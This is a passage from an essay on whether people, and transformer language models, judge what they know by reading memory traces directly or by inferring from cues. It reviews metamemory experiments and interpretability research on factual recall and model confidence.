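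The evidence on timing is weaker. In the next experiment, 60 students decided whether each question should count towards their score on a later test. Half decided as soon as they had read it, after 2.2 seconds on average, and half had to wait ten seconds. The students who decided quickly said yes to 48% of the questions with large categories and 35% of those with small ones, although category size should have made little difference to quick decisions if accessibility acts only after a search. When another 20 students decided even faster, in 1.7 seconds, the figures were 55% and 48%. The interaction between familiarity and category size was significant only in the delayed group, but a direct test found no significant difference in the interaction between the delayed and quick groups, so these results don't show that timing changed it.

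Koriat and Levy-Sadot responded by dividing accessibility into two parts. Some associations come up automatically while a person reads the question, and possible answers come up later, in a deliberate search that depends on familiarity. This explanation is plausible, but they added it after seeing the results. They also mention a 1997 experiment by Schwartz and Smith on the tip-of-the-tongue feeling, in which the amount of available information mattered only when familiarity was low. The case that people use both familiarity and accessibility is strong, but it is much less certain that familiarity has to come first before accessibility can have an effect.

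### Does it matter whether the fragments are right?

Koriat's model leaves out people's reasoning about what they recall. He accepts that they sometimes do this, especially late in a search, when they may reject a clue because it conflicts with something else they know. Early on, he thinks, they respond to the sheer amount. In his 1995 experiments, quick ratings were no lower for deceptive questions that drew many different wrong answers (78.4) than for those that drew only a few (77.5), so conflict between possible answers seemed to make no difference. (His later self-consistency model, which concerns confidence in a chosen answer, makes agreement central.)

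Thomas, Bulevich and Dubois (2012), in *An analysis of the determinants of the feeling of knowing*, argued that the correctness of recalled fragments does matter when the fragments concern meaning. In their first experiment, 46 students saw 60 pairs of unrelated words, printed in red or blue. They later saw the first word of each pair and tried to recall the second. If they failed, they could say what colour the missing word had been and whether it belonged to the same category as the first word, as lemon does with kiwi. They could skip either question. They then rated their chances of recognising the missing word from 1 to 10.

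When students answered only the colour question, their ratings were similar whether they were right or wrong, but when they answered only the category question, ratings averaged 4.81 if they were right and 4.05 if they were wrong. A second experiment, with 31 students and pairs of pictures, found a larger difference for category (4.87 against 3.14) and no reliable difference for a visual detail (whether the missing picture was more textured than the one shown). Even so, Thomas and colleagues found that how much people recalled influenced their ratings more than whether it was correct.

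These results conflict with Koriat's experiment on invented words, where a correct impression of a word's meaning raised the feeling of knowing hardly more than a wrong one. The kind of fragment may explain the conflict, because a category narrows the possible answers more than knowing whether a word is good or bad. The conflict may also be partly noise, since each student in the first experiment by Thomas and colleagues contributed only about two or three items to each average.

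Correctness could affect the feeling in at least three ways. A person may check a fragment against other things she remembers, and correct fragments are more likely to pass the check. Correct fragments may come to mind faster, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge. Or she may have some direct access to the trace, which would be stronger for the words whose category she remembers correctly. Only direct access would support Hart, and the experiments by Thomas and colleagues can't separate it from the others.

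The appeal to ease also makes the accessibility model hard to falsify, because Koriat could attribute any effect of correctness to an unmeasured difference in speed or vividness. Separating ease from correctness requires experiments that make information come to mind more easily without making it more likely to be correct.

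## What do fluency effects and tip-of-the-tongue states leave of direct access?

Kelley and Lindsay (1993) had people read a list of words before answering questions such as "What was Buffalo Bill's last name?", so that answers on the list would come to mind faster. According to the National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994), people who had read the right answer, Cody, gave it more often, more quickly and with more confidence. Those who had read a related wrong answer, Hickok (another figure of the American West), were more likely to give that one confidently. Their confidence therefore followed fluency, the ease with which an answer comes to mind, even when the answer was wrong.

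A monitor that responds to any stored answer might also detect "Hickok", but that would be a word the person had just read, not knowledge of Buffalo Bill's name.

Jacoby and Kelley (1987) had people solve anagrams, such as "fscar", and rate how hard other people would find them. The National Research Council reports that people who had already read some of the solutions in a list solved those anagrams faster and rated them as easier for others, even when the researchers had told them about this effect. The bias disappeared only when they also had to say whether each solution had been on the list. Another group saw each solution just before its anagram, so they couldn't experience how hard it was to solve and had to use rules, such as that rare words are harder. Their ratings matched actual solving times less well than the biased ratings did, so even a biased feeling of ease can predict difficulty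 better than a poor theory.

### When easy retrieval predicts worse recall

In *The Mismeasure of Memory*, Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998) looked for tasks in which answers that come easily now are harder to recall later. In their first experiment, students answered 20 general-knowledge questions, pressing a key as soon as they had an answer. They then estimated their chances of writing down that answer on a blank page about 20 minutes later, without seeing the question. Earlier research had shown that people do better on this test with answers they took longer to find, probably because a long search leaves a richer memory of the search.

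The researchers sorted each student's answers into four groups by speed, with average times ranging from 2.8 to 10 seconds. Students gave their highest estimates to the fastest answers but later recalled the slowest ones best. The reversal was weaker for single questions, where the gamma correlation between estimates and later recall was −0.04, so the estimates were almost unrelated to recall.

The second experiment produced a clearer reversal. After each list of 13 words, 103 students wrote down the words they remembered and estimated their chances of recalling each one again at the end of the session. They tended to begin with the last words on the list, which were still fresh. They later recalled 49% of the words from the first quarter of their output and about 61% of the others, but they had estimated 52% for the first quarter and 42% for the last quarter. Gamma between their estimates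 and final recall was −0.18.

In a third experiment, with short lists of word pairs, students recalled the last pair best when tested immediately and worst when tested at the end. Only the students with poorer memories rated their chances of recalling it later as high. The others may have understood that fresh memories fade and corrected for this in their ratings.

Benjamin and colleagues consider the objection that people retrieve some answers faster, and give them higher estimates of later recall, because they know them better. They reply that better-known answers should then also have been easier to recall later. This reply counts against a monitor that detects how retrievable a memory will be on the later test, but not against one that detects its present strength. Someone who could directly sense how firmly she knows that Paris is the capital of France would also give "Paris" a high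 estimate, and she would be wrong because the final test depended on remembering that she had given that answer. Similarly, the last words on a list are strong in memory for a few seconds, so high estimates for them could also reflect present strength.

A better test would change ease without changing lasting memory strength. Benjamin and colleagues cite an unpublished 1993 experiment by Lee, Narens and Nelson that came close. Presenting a target word subliminally raised people's judgments of learning but did not affect whether they eventually recalled it.

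### Large print, fluency and beliefs

Print size has very little effect on memory, so it offers another way to test whether people's predictions follow memory itself or a cue. In *Memory Predictions Are Influenced by Perceptual Information*, Rhodes and Castel (2008) showed 20 students words in 18-point or 48-point type and asked how likely they were to recall each one. The average judgment was 48.6 for the small words and 60.8 for the large ones, but the students recalled both equally well.

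The effect persisted despite several attempts to remove it. It remained on a second list, after students had taken a test from which they could have learned that size made no difference. It also remained when students predicted forgetting instead of remembering, so they weren't just matching large words to large numbers. When the researchers warned 54 students that size doesn't affect memory, the difference shrank but did not disappear (48.0 against 44.4).

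Rhodes and Castel thought that large words got higher judgments because they were easier to read. In their last experiment, they printed half the words in alternating capital and lowercase letters, as in "PiAnO", which made them hard to read at either size. Size no longer affected judgments of those words, but it still affected judgments of words in normal type.

The alternative is that people believe large print is more memorable. In *Metamemory and memory for a wide range of font sizes*, Undorf and Zimdahl (2019) separated the two explanations by using sizes from 6 to 500 points. Very large words are harder to read than medium-sized ones, and people took longer to decide whether they were real words. If judgments of memorability depended on ease of reading, they should have fallen for the largest type, but they kept rising.

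*Association and dissociation between judgments of learning and memory* (Chang and Brainerd, 2022) reviews conflicting evidence from other laboratories. In some studies, people identified large words faster, and this speed difference statistically explained part of the effect of print size on their judgments. In others, people identified large words no faster, and their beliefs about print size before the experiment predicted how much it affected their judgments. Much of the disagreement is about which measure of speed captures fluency.

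Beliefs seem the better explanation for the print-size effect, mainly because of the results with very large type. If so, people are not always aware of using them. Of the 54 students whom Rhodes and Castel had warned, 37 said that size hadn't influenced them, but their judgments still showed a difference of 3.3 points, compared with 4.3 for those who said it had. People can also hold a correct belief and fail to use it. *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* (2026) cites studies in which people learned from experience that mental imagery works better than repetition, and said so when asked about the two strategies, but did not apply this when judging single items. The print-size result also does not carry over to every fluency effect. In the anagram experiment, people who had to rely on rules did worse than people who had the experience of solving, so the solvers must have been using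 something besides those rules.

Both explanations fit Koriat's (1997) cue-utilisation framework, which treats judgments of learning as inferences from three kinds of cue. Intrinsic cues are properties of the material, such as whether two words are related. Extrinsic cues are the conditions of learning and testing, such as how many times a person will study an item. Mnemonic cues are internal signs, such as fluency. A person may apply a belief directly to an intrinsic or extrinsic cue ("related words are easier to remember"), or the cue may affect her judgment through a mnemonic cue, as when related words feel easier to learn. The framework also predicts that people will give extrinsic cues too little weight. Kornell, Rhodes and colleagues (2011) report in *The Ease of Processing Heuristic and the Stability Bias* that people often ignore future chances to study and the time until the test.

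The print-size effect is only partly an illusion. Chang and Brainerd combined the results of 103 experiments on memory and found that people remember larger words slightly better. Print size is a somewhat valid cue, but people give it too much weight.

More recent experiments show that judgments can match memory in one setting and fail in another. *The Illusion of Knowing*, a conference abstract by Simpson, Saito and Brady (2026), describes statistical models trained to predict, from an image's features, how well people remember it and how well they expect to. The features that predicted memory only partly overlapped with those that predicted judgments. Bathroom-related features, for instance, predicted better memory but lower judgments. The researchers then assembled new sets of images in which features that had predicted good memory were too common to stand out. This reversed which images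 people remembered best, but not which ones they expected to remember. In further experiments with scenes and sentences, however, judgments quickly adapted to the set and matched memory. The abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is better evidence that judgments and memory can diverge than of how often they do.

### The word on the tip of the tongue

In a tip-of-the-tongue state, a person can't produce a word but feels that she is about to. This experience seems to favour direct access more than any other in the literature. Koriat writes that he sometimes feels he can detect the missing word and follow it as it emerges into consciousness. Brown and McNeill (1966) read people definitions of rare words and found that people in a tip-of-the-tongue state could often give the word's first letter or number of syllables. Koriat and Lieblich (1974) found that these partial details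 were more likely to be right when people reported a tip-of-the-tongue state than when they said they didn't know the word.

According to direct-access theories, the word in a tip-of-the-tongue state is active enough for the person to sense but not to retrieve. The transmission-deficit model (Burke, MacKay and colleagues, 1991) describes how this could happen. The word's meaning becomes active, but too little activation reaches its sounds because age or lack of use has weakened the connections between them.

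The model could be right about why retrieval fails and still not explain why the person feels close to the word. She may feel close because a first letter and some related facts have come to mind, as in the accessibility model. A partly active word would also supply more correct fragments, which would account for the 1974 result. Evidence for direct access would have to show that the feeling varies with the word's activation even when the fragments are the same.

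Other evidence counts against direct access. Koriat (1998), in *Illusions of Knowing*, describes a later study in which he and Lieblich compared many definitions. Definitions that more often led people to the right word were no more or less likely to produce a feeling of knowing or a tip-of-the-tongue state. Some definitions regularly produced strong feelings that turned out to be wrong, which is hard to explain if activation of the right word causes the feeling. If a wrong word was active instead, the feeling doesn't show that the right one is in memory.

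### Why delayed judgments are so accurate

Suppose someone studies the pair "ocean–tree" and then judges whether she will recall "tree" when she sees "ocean". If she judges immediately, she predicts her later recall very poorly. Nelson and Dunlosky found in 1991 that predictions become almost perfect if people wait several minutes and see only the first word when they judge. Benjamin and colleagues note that delayed predictions are also correctly higher after imagery than after rote repetition, and after spaced than after massed practice, while immediate predictions are not. We would expect this accuracy if people could read the strength of a memory.

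Nelson and Dunlosky's simpler explanation was that people try to recall the target and judge by the result. Right after study, a target such as "tree" is still in short-term memory, so the attempt succeeds for every pair and doesn't help the person predict which ones she will remember. After a delay, she has to retrieve the target from long-term memory, as she will on the test.

An invented example shows how accurate this strategy can be. A person studies 100 pairs and, at the delayed judgment, recalls 50 targets and says "yes" to those only. On the final test, she recalls 45 of those 50 and 5 of the others. There are 45 × 45 = 2,025 pairs of items in the right order and 5 × 5 = 25 in the wrong order:

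gamma = (2,025 − 25) / (2,025 + 25) = 0.98

She needs no information about the trace beyond whether one attempt at recall succeeded.

The best evidence for this explanation is that the advantage of waiting largely disappears if the person sees both words, "ocean" and "tree", when she makes the delayed judgment. Seeing the answer prevents her from finding out whether she would have recalled it. A monitor of the stored memory should work equally well whether or not the screen shows the target, because the memory is the same.

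Part of the accuracy may come from practice rather than monitoring. Spellman and Bjork (1992) pointed out that an attempt to recall a word is also practice. If it succeeds, the word becomes easier to recall on the final test, so making the judgment helps to make it accurate.

### Does memory strength add anything?

Some judgments still seem to follow memory strength after researchers account for the obvious cues. In Koriat's letter experiments, students gave higher ratings to correct reports than to incorrect ones of the same length. In Schunn and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the number of times people had answered a problem predicted their "retrieve" choices independently of how often they had seen it.

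Such results are hard to interpret because researchers measure the cues imperfectly. For example, if they measure ease by response time alone, memory strength may still predict the judgment simply because stronger memories are also more vivid.

A different test is whether people's judgments predict memory better than the cues do. They did not in Koriat's first letter experiment, and he reports the same for the second, where recognition correlated 0.56 with the number of letters recalled and 0.47 with people's ratings. Noise in the ratings could still hide a small contribution from the memory trace.

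Koriat also mentions a neurological argument for a specialised monitor. Damage to the frontal lobes can make feelings of knowing less accurate, and some researchers have suggested that this is because it selectively impairs monitoring. This supports the idea that monitoring is partly separate from memory, but inferring from cues also depends on brain systems, and damage to those systems would have the same effect.

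### Three claims about access to the trace

Psychologists who deny direct access may be making any of three claims, and the evidence treats them differently.

Delayed judgments of learning can use the memory trace, so the strongest cue-based claim, that no judgment uses the trace at all, is false. A person who sees "ocean", recalls "tree" and predicts that she will recall it again has based her prediction on the stored memory, but she did so by retrieving it rather than by inspecting it with a separate monitor.

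The narrower claim that judgments use only the products of retrieval (what comes to mind and how easily) fits many feelings of knowing after a failed search, but not all metamemory judgments. People chose "retrieve" for arithmetic problems that only looked familiar, before they had time to recall an answer. Print size changes judgments about words that are still on the screen, when there is nothing to retrieve. People also sometimes reason explicitly, like the man who knows that he has never followed cricket.

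The human evidence best supports the claim that people weigh many cues when they judge their memory, some of them close to the memory trace. Schulz, Bröder and colleagues (2026), in *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions*, note that earlier research has found people combining several cues in judgments of learning. The weights can be very unequal. In one of Rhodes and Castel's experiments, students' judgments of learning were 49 points higher for related word pairs than for unrelated ones, but only 3.5 points higher for pairs in large type than for those in small type. Relatedness was also by far the better guide to recall, which it raised by 58 points.

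Cues differ in how closely they depend on the memory trace. Whether someone can recall a word after a delay depends on it heavily, the speed of an answer somewhat less, and print size hardly at all. Someone who relies mostly on the cues that depend most on the trace can therefore judge her memory as accurately as someone who reads the trace directly. These experiments don't show that people can also read the trace directly, but they can't rule out that doing so makes a small contribution. Psychologists can estimate the strength of a person's memory only by having her recall, recognise or relearn something, so they have no independent measurement of the trace to compare with her judgment.

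## What is a memory trace in a transformer, and could a model read it directly?

Psychologists can't measure a memory trace directly, but researchers can copy every weight of an open language model. Everything the model keeps from training is in those weights, so its memory trace must be some property of them. Before asking whether a model reads the trace when it makes judgments, we need to know which property it is and how the weights produce an answer.

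### How a transformer stores and recalls a fact

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The feed-forward part (also called an MLP) then changes each token's hidden state separately. Feed-forward parts hold about two-thirds of the weights, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that they work as a memory with thousands of small entries. Each entry pairs a key with a value, and both are lists of numbers as long as the hidden state. The layer compares the hidden state x with every key k and adds up the values v in proportion to the match:

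output = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + …

The product x · k is large when the hidden state resembles the key, and f turns negative matches into zero.

The researchers tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 entries per layer. They sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 passages that best matched each key, and had graduate students look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In lower layers the passages often shared only their last word, while in upper layers they tended to share a topic, such as television shows. But a single entry is not a stored fact, since a typical passage activated hundreds of entries per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every single entry.

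Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know which hidden states matter for recalling a particular fact. They introduced causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right continuation is "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, they record every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", so that the model loses track of the subject and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
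3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back one hidden state from the clean run.

The effect of that state is the amount of probability it brings back:

effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

They traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 of 48, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward contribution at that token brought back at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that the feed-forward parts of the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

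To test this, they rewrote facts by treating one feed-forward matrix as a memory, calculating the smallest change that would link "Space Needle" to "Paris", and adding that change to the weights. On a standard set of 10,000 such edits, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

A year later, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how information moves from the subject to the answer. They used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". In the early layers, the feed-forward parts add related information to the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name. For "Iron Man", this hidden state pointed to words such as "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Information about the relation ("is owned by") then reaches the last token of the prompt.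 Finally, attention in the upper layers uses the relation to extract the matching attribute ("Apple") from the subject's hidden state. Blocking attention from the last token to the subject in a band of middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

These models process text from left to right, so "is owned by" cannot influence the enrichment of "Beats Music". A well-known subject will therefore bring up plenty of related material whether or not the model has learned the fact in question. Koriat's students were in a similar position when a question brought many things to mind but not the answer.

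### Does each fact have a location?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used 652 facts that GPT-J knew to test whether edits work best where causal tracing locates a fact, as they should if tracing finds where the fact is stored. For edits at layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 16 to 20, but an edit at layer 6 could still overwrite them.

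One weakness of this test is that edits at layer 6 almost always worked, with an average score of 99%, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact. In those tests the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, and tracing still explained at most another 3.2%. To account for this, they suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also distinguish tracing, which finds the hidden states that carry a fact while the model runs, from editing, which finds the weights where a change can override the output.

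Later work has further weakened the evidence from editing. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied general truthfulness, not single facts, in Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion weights. Its attention is divided into 1,024 units called heads, and a probe had picked out 16 of them as the location of truthfulness. The best possible edit to those 16 heads made the model about as truthful as retraining it without limiting the changes to those heads. But the best possible edit to 16 random heads often worked just as well, and so did editing just one randomly chosen head in 5 of 24 trials.

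The traced location of a fact also depends on how the question is worded. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. They tried only a few examples, but *Knowledge Localization* (2024) reports more generally that, for many facts, the neurons involved change with the query. According to *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), a model can compute the same fact along several separate paths, each skipping some layers.

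The kind of model matters too. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found the familiar feed-forward pattern in GPT-2 XL and a small Llama model. In two small models built on Alibaba's Qwen, early attention contributed more. Their evidence is mixed, because cutting those attention layers out of the restored run made little difference, and the effect returned only when they blocked the layers more thoroughly. In contrast, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two sites that Meng and colleagues found, an early one at the end of the subject's name and a late one at the answer, in all four models tested, some of which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

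Information therefore seems to take a fairly regular route during recall, at least in small and mid-sized models, but no single place holds a given fact. The safest way to define a transformer's memory trace is by its function, as whatever about the weights makes "Seattle" the likely answer to a question about the Space Needle. A monitor could not work by checking a fixed address for each fact, because facts have no such addresses.

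An edit may not leave the same kind of trace as training. Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that Elon Musk was born in Germany. In the original model, words linked to South Africa first appeared among the leading candidates at layer 39, but after the edit "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24. This is only one example, but it is a reason to be careful with experiments that edit a fact and then test the model's judgments of its own knowledge.

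### Facts that a model stores but can't recall

Hart's monitor would be pointless in a model that could recall everything it had stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to see whether the models had stored facts they could not recall.

To test storage, they showed a model the passage leading up to a fact, about 116 words on average, and had it finish the sentence in one task and answer a question about the fact in another. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage. Two asked for the fact in its original order (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). The model tried each question eight times and passed if it was right more than half the time. A fact counted as stored if the model passed at least one of the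 two tasks with the passage, and as known if it passed all four questions without the passage.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, both from 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them directly. When they could write out some reasoning first, the failures fell to 11–12%. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed pages and directly recalled 84.6% of those. For the least-viewed pages, it had stored 94.5% of the facts and directly recalled 63.3% of those.

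Part of this gap comes from the scoring rule. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each question, with or without the passage, it would pass at least one of two storage tasks for 99% of facts (1 − 0.1²) but all four recall questions for only 66% (0.9⁴). Real questions about the same fact are not independent, so the rule has a smaller effect than this, but it would still exaggerate the gap, and more so for rare facts.

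The reverse questions provide better evidence. Most of the models were worse at these than at direct questions when they had to produce the answer. In a multiple-choice test, none of the 13 did clearly worse on reverse questions, and nine did better. So the link between the band and the club was there, and the models could use it once they saw the right option. People who recognise an answer they couldn't recall are in the same state. Written reasoning also recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the reasoning models among the 13 couldn't recall directly, compared with 5–20% of those they hadn't stored. (Some of the recovered facts may have been near misses, which had failed only one of the four questions.)

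In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for unexpressed knowledge in the hidden states. They asked three models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 9 billion weights, about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They paired right answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer ranked higher. They ranked the answers by several scores based only on the model's output probabilities, and then by a probe trained on hidden states from other questions. The probe always outperformed the best output score, by 40% on average, but the advantage was 57% for Google's Gemma and only 14% for Meta's Llama.

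On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong one on 9% of questions, although the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test that also required the model to give the right answer a probability below 1%.

The researchers' own example leaves room for doubt about whether the model knew those answers. When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" highest, and both counted as right. But a probe that favoured answers sharing a word with the question would have done the same.

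*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) makes a broader version of this objection. When a probe is used in the usual way, to predict whether a generated answer is right, ten simple features of the answer's text did at least as well as the hidden states. The paper also describes a stricter test, in which a model follows an ant's moves on a grid and nothing about a stated final position reveals whether it is right. On short paths, a probe separated right from wrong positions with a score of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's own output and 0.5 for chance. A model can therefore contain some information that is missing from its output. However, this task tests a calculation, and the case that facts can be hidden in the same way is weaker.

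If these facts exist, researchers could run a version of Hart's experiment on a model. They could collect questions the model fails to answer, sort them by whether it has stored the answer, and compare its judgments on the two sets. Neither Calderon and colleagues nor Gekhman and colleagues did this, because they were studying what models know, not whether models can judge what they know.

### A memory small enough to work out by hand

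Such a judgment could be based on the signals a memory produces when it receives a question. A tiny linear associative memory is enough to show what these signals are. Meng and colleagues relied on this kind of memory, an idea from 1972, when they rewrote facts in a transformer.

Suppose that the memory holds two facts. The key for the Space Needle is k₁ = (1, 0, 0), and its value v₁ stands for Seattle. The key for the Eiffel Tower is k₂ = (0, 1, 0), and its value v₂ stands for Paris. The two values have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, like the keys. The weights W are the sum of the two associations, and a query q gets back each value in proportion to how well q matches its key:

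W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ

Wq = (k₁ · q) v₁ + (k₂ · q) v₂

Each candidate answer's score is then the amount of its value in the output. The margin is the difference between the two scores.

| Query | Output | Length | Seattle | Paris | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), a stored key | v₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0), never stored | 0.6v₁ + 0.8v₂ | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| (0, 0, 1), unlike either key | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

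The length in the second row is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, the same as for the stored key. Length in this memory measures how much of the query is made up of parts already stored, so it signals familiarity and separates the first two queries from the third. Confidence based only on length would be as high for the second query as for the first. People made a similar error when they chose "retrieve" for 23 # 14 because they had practised 23 × 14. Only the margin separates the first query, which has a stored answer, from the second, which looks familiar but has no answer of its own.

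It is tempting to say that a judge that uses the margin reads the trace. But the margin can be high when the memory has never stored the fact. Take a second memory that has no entry for (1, 0, 0). It does have two neighbouring keys, each at an angle of 60 degrees to that query, and both are linked to Seattle. Each neighbour matches the query by 0.5, so the output is

0.5v₁ + 0.5v₁ = v₁

This is the same list of numbers that the first memory returned, but the second memory's output is a guess based on two similar cases and may be wrong. A later step that sees only the output cannot distinguish the guess from the stored fact. A false association would also go undetected, because a memory that linked the Space Needle to Paris would return Paris with a margin of 1.

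The margin can also be low for a fact that the memory does hold, because the keys in a large memory overlap. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) shows that a linear memory can store a number of facts nearly proportional to its number of weights. That is far more than the length of its keys, which is the largest number of keys that can all be at right angles to one another. If k₁ and k₂ in the first memory overlapped by 0.6, asking about the Space Needle would return v₁ + 0.6v₂, and the margin would fall from 1 to 0.4. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) uses this margin to explain how feed-forward parts store so many facts, whereas earlier work had considered only storage.

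A real transformer adds each layer's output to a running hidden state and rescales that state many times, so its judgments can't just equal the length or the margin of one layer's output. But both kinds of signal are available to later layers, and experiments are needed to determine which one a model's judgments follow.

### What it could mean for a model to read its memory

In the most literal sense, direct access would mean that a model examines its own weights, which it doesn't do when it answers a question. In the equations above, the weights only multiply an input, and later layers receive Wq, never W. Someone could reconstruct W from enough different queries, since a query along each axis returns one column, but a single question doesn't do that. A transformer also has nothing like the disk directory in Koriat's comparison. A model that can run programs could open the file that contains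 its weights, but it would then be studying them as an outside researcher does. We can tell from the architecture alone, without testing models' judgments, that they have no direct access in this sense.

People probably can't inspect a memory at rest either. The engram consists of lasting changes in the connections between brain cells, and those connections affect what a person thinks or does only when activity passes through them. A question, a smell or a stray thought has to start that activity. Hart's monitor would also have needed to send a signal into memory and respond to what came back. If direct access meant inspecting a memory at rest, the way brains store memories would rule it out regardless of how feelings of knowing arise, and the experiments with familiar cue words and strengthened targets would have been unnecessary.

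In a looser sense, a model reads its memory directly if it reads the hidden state that carries the answer. There is good evidence that models do something like this. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how Google's Gemma 3 27B rates answers it has already given. They found information about confidence in the hidden state just after the answer, before the prompt had asked for a rating. When they moved that state from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one, the stated confidence dropped, although the question and answer stayed the same. For judgments made before answering, Fu and colleagues found that the signal in Qwen2.5 models peaks about two-thirds of the way through the layers, later than where Meng and colleagues traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL.

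Both theories predict that a judgment will depend on the hidden state that carries the answer. That state also carries the familiarity of the question, the strength of rival answers and whatever else the question has brought up, just as the toy memory's output has both a length and a margin. In Koriat's accessibility model, people judge by the products of retrieval, and this hidden state is one of them. Finding that a judgment depends on it therefore doesn't show whether the judgment is based on the stored fact or on the cues that came with it.

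The meaning that experiments can test is that the judgment changes with what the model has stored when the cues stay the same. Write J for the judgment and compare questions, or versions of a model, that share the same cues:

b = average J (fact stored, same cues) − average J (fact not stored, same cues)

This plays the same role as the b in the weighted sum for the human experiments.

What a test shows depends on which cues the researchers hold fixed. The cues in the question are the easiest to control. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) divides the information in a hidden state into a public part, such as the topic, which any model could get by reading the question, and a private part, such as whether this model's own retrieval succeeded. A probe on a second model's hidden states estimates how well the public part alone can predict the first model's errors. This control is useful, but retrieval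 success is itself a cue, so a judgment that uses private information passes a test for privileged access but may still be an inference from how easily an answer came up.

The researchers also need a definite list of cues to hold fixed, such as the wording of the question, the familiarity of its terms, the number of candidate answers that come up, and the margin between them. They cannot hold everything fixed, because the judgment is computed from hidden states. Two runs with identical hidden states would produce identical judgments, and b would be zero by construction. If b is zero with the listed cues fixed, and the experiment is large enough to detect a small effect, those cues are sufficient to explain the judgment. If b is above zero, the model is using either something closer to the trace or a cue that nobody listed.

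Psychologists face the same ambiguity, but in an open model researchers can record every hidden state, look for the missing cue, and alter it to see whether the judgment changes. They can also make two copies of the model that differ in one fact and ask both the same question, which keeps the wording constant. The copies may still differ in how familiar the subject is to them, so researchers would have to measure familiarity separately.

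## How much of a model's apparent self-knowledge comes from the question alone?

A language model can learn to predict which questions it will answer correctly. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained an Anthropic model with 52 billion weights to do this. They sampled 30 of its answers to each trivia question and counted how many were right. They then added an output called P(IK), for "probability that I know", and fine-tuned the model to make P(IK) match the share of right answers. On new trivia questions, P(IK) separated those the model could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.86.

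The researchers also tested P(IK) on other tasks, and compared it with a version trained on the first four tasks in this table:

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The model trained only on trivia did better than chance on every task, so some of what it learned carried over. But outside trivia and arithmetic, its results were much weaker and its predicted probabilities were mostly too low.

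P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when the researchers put an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

A careful reader could make many of these predictions without knowing anything about the model. Anyone can see that 33 × 849 is harder than 5 + 2, or that an article about Idaho's hall of fame reveals the state.

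### Topic, format and difficulty

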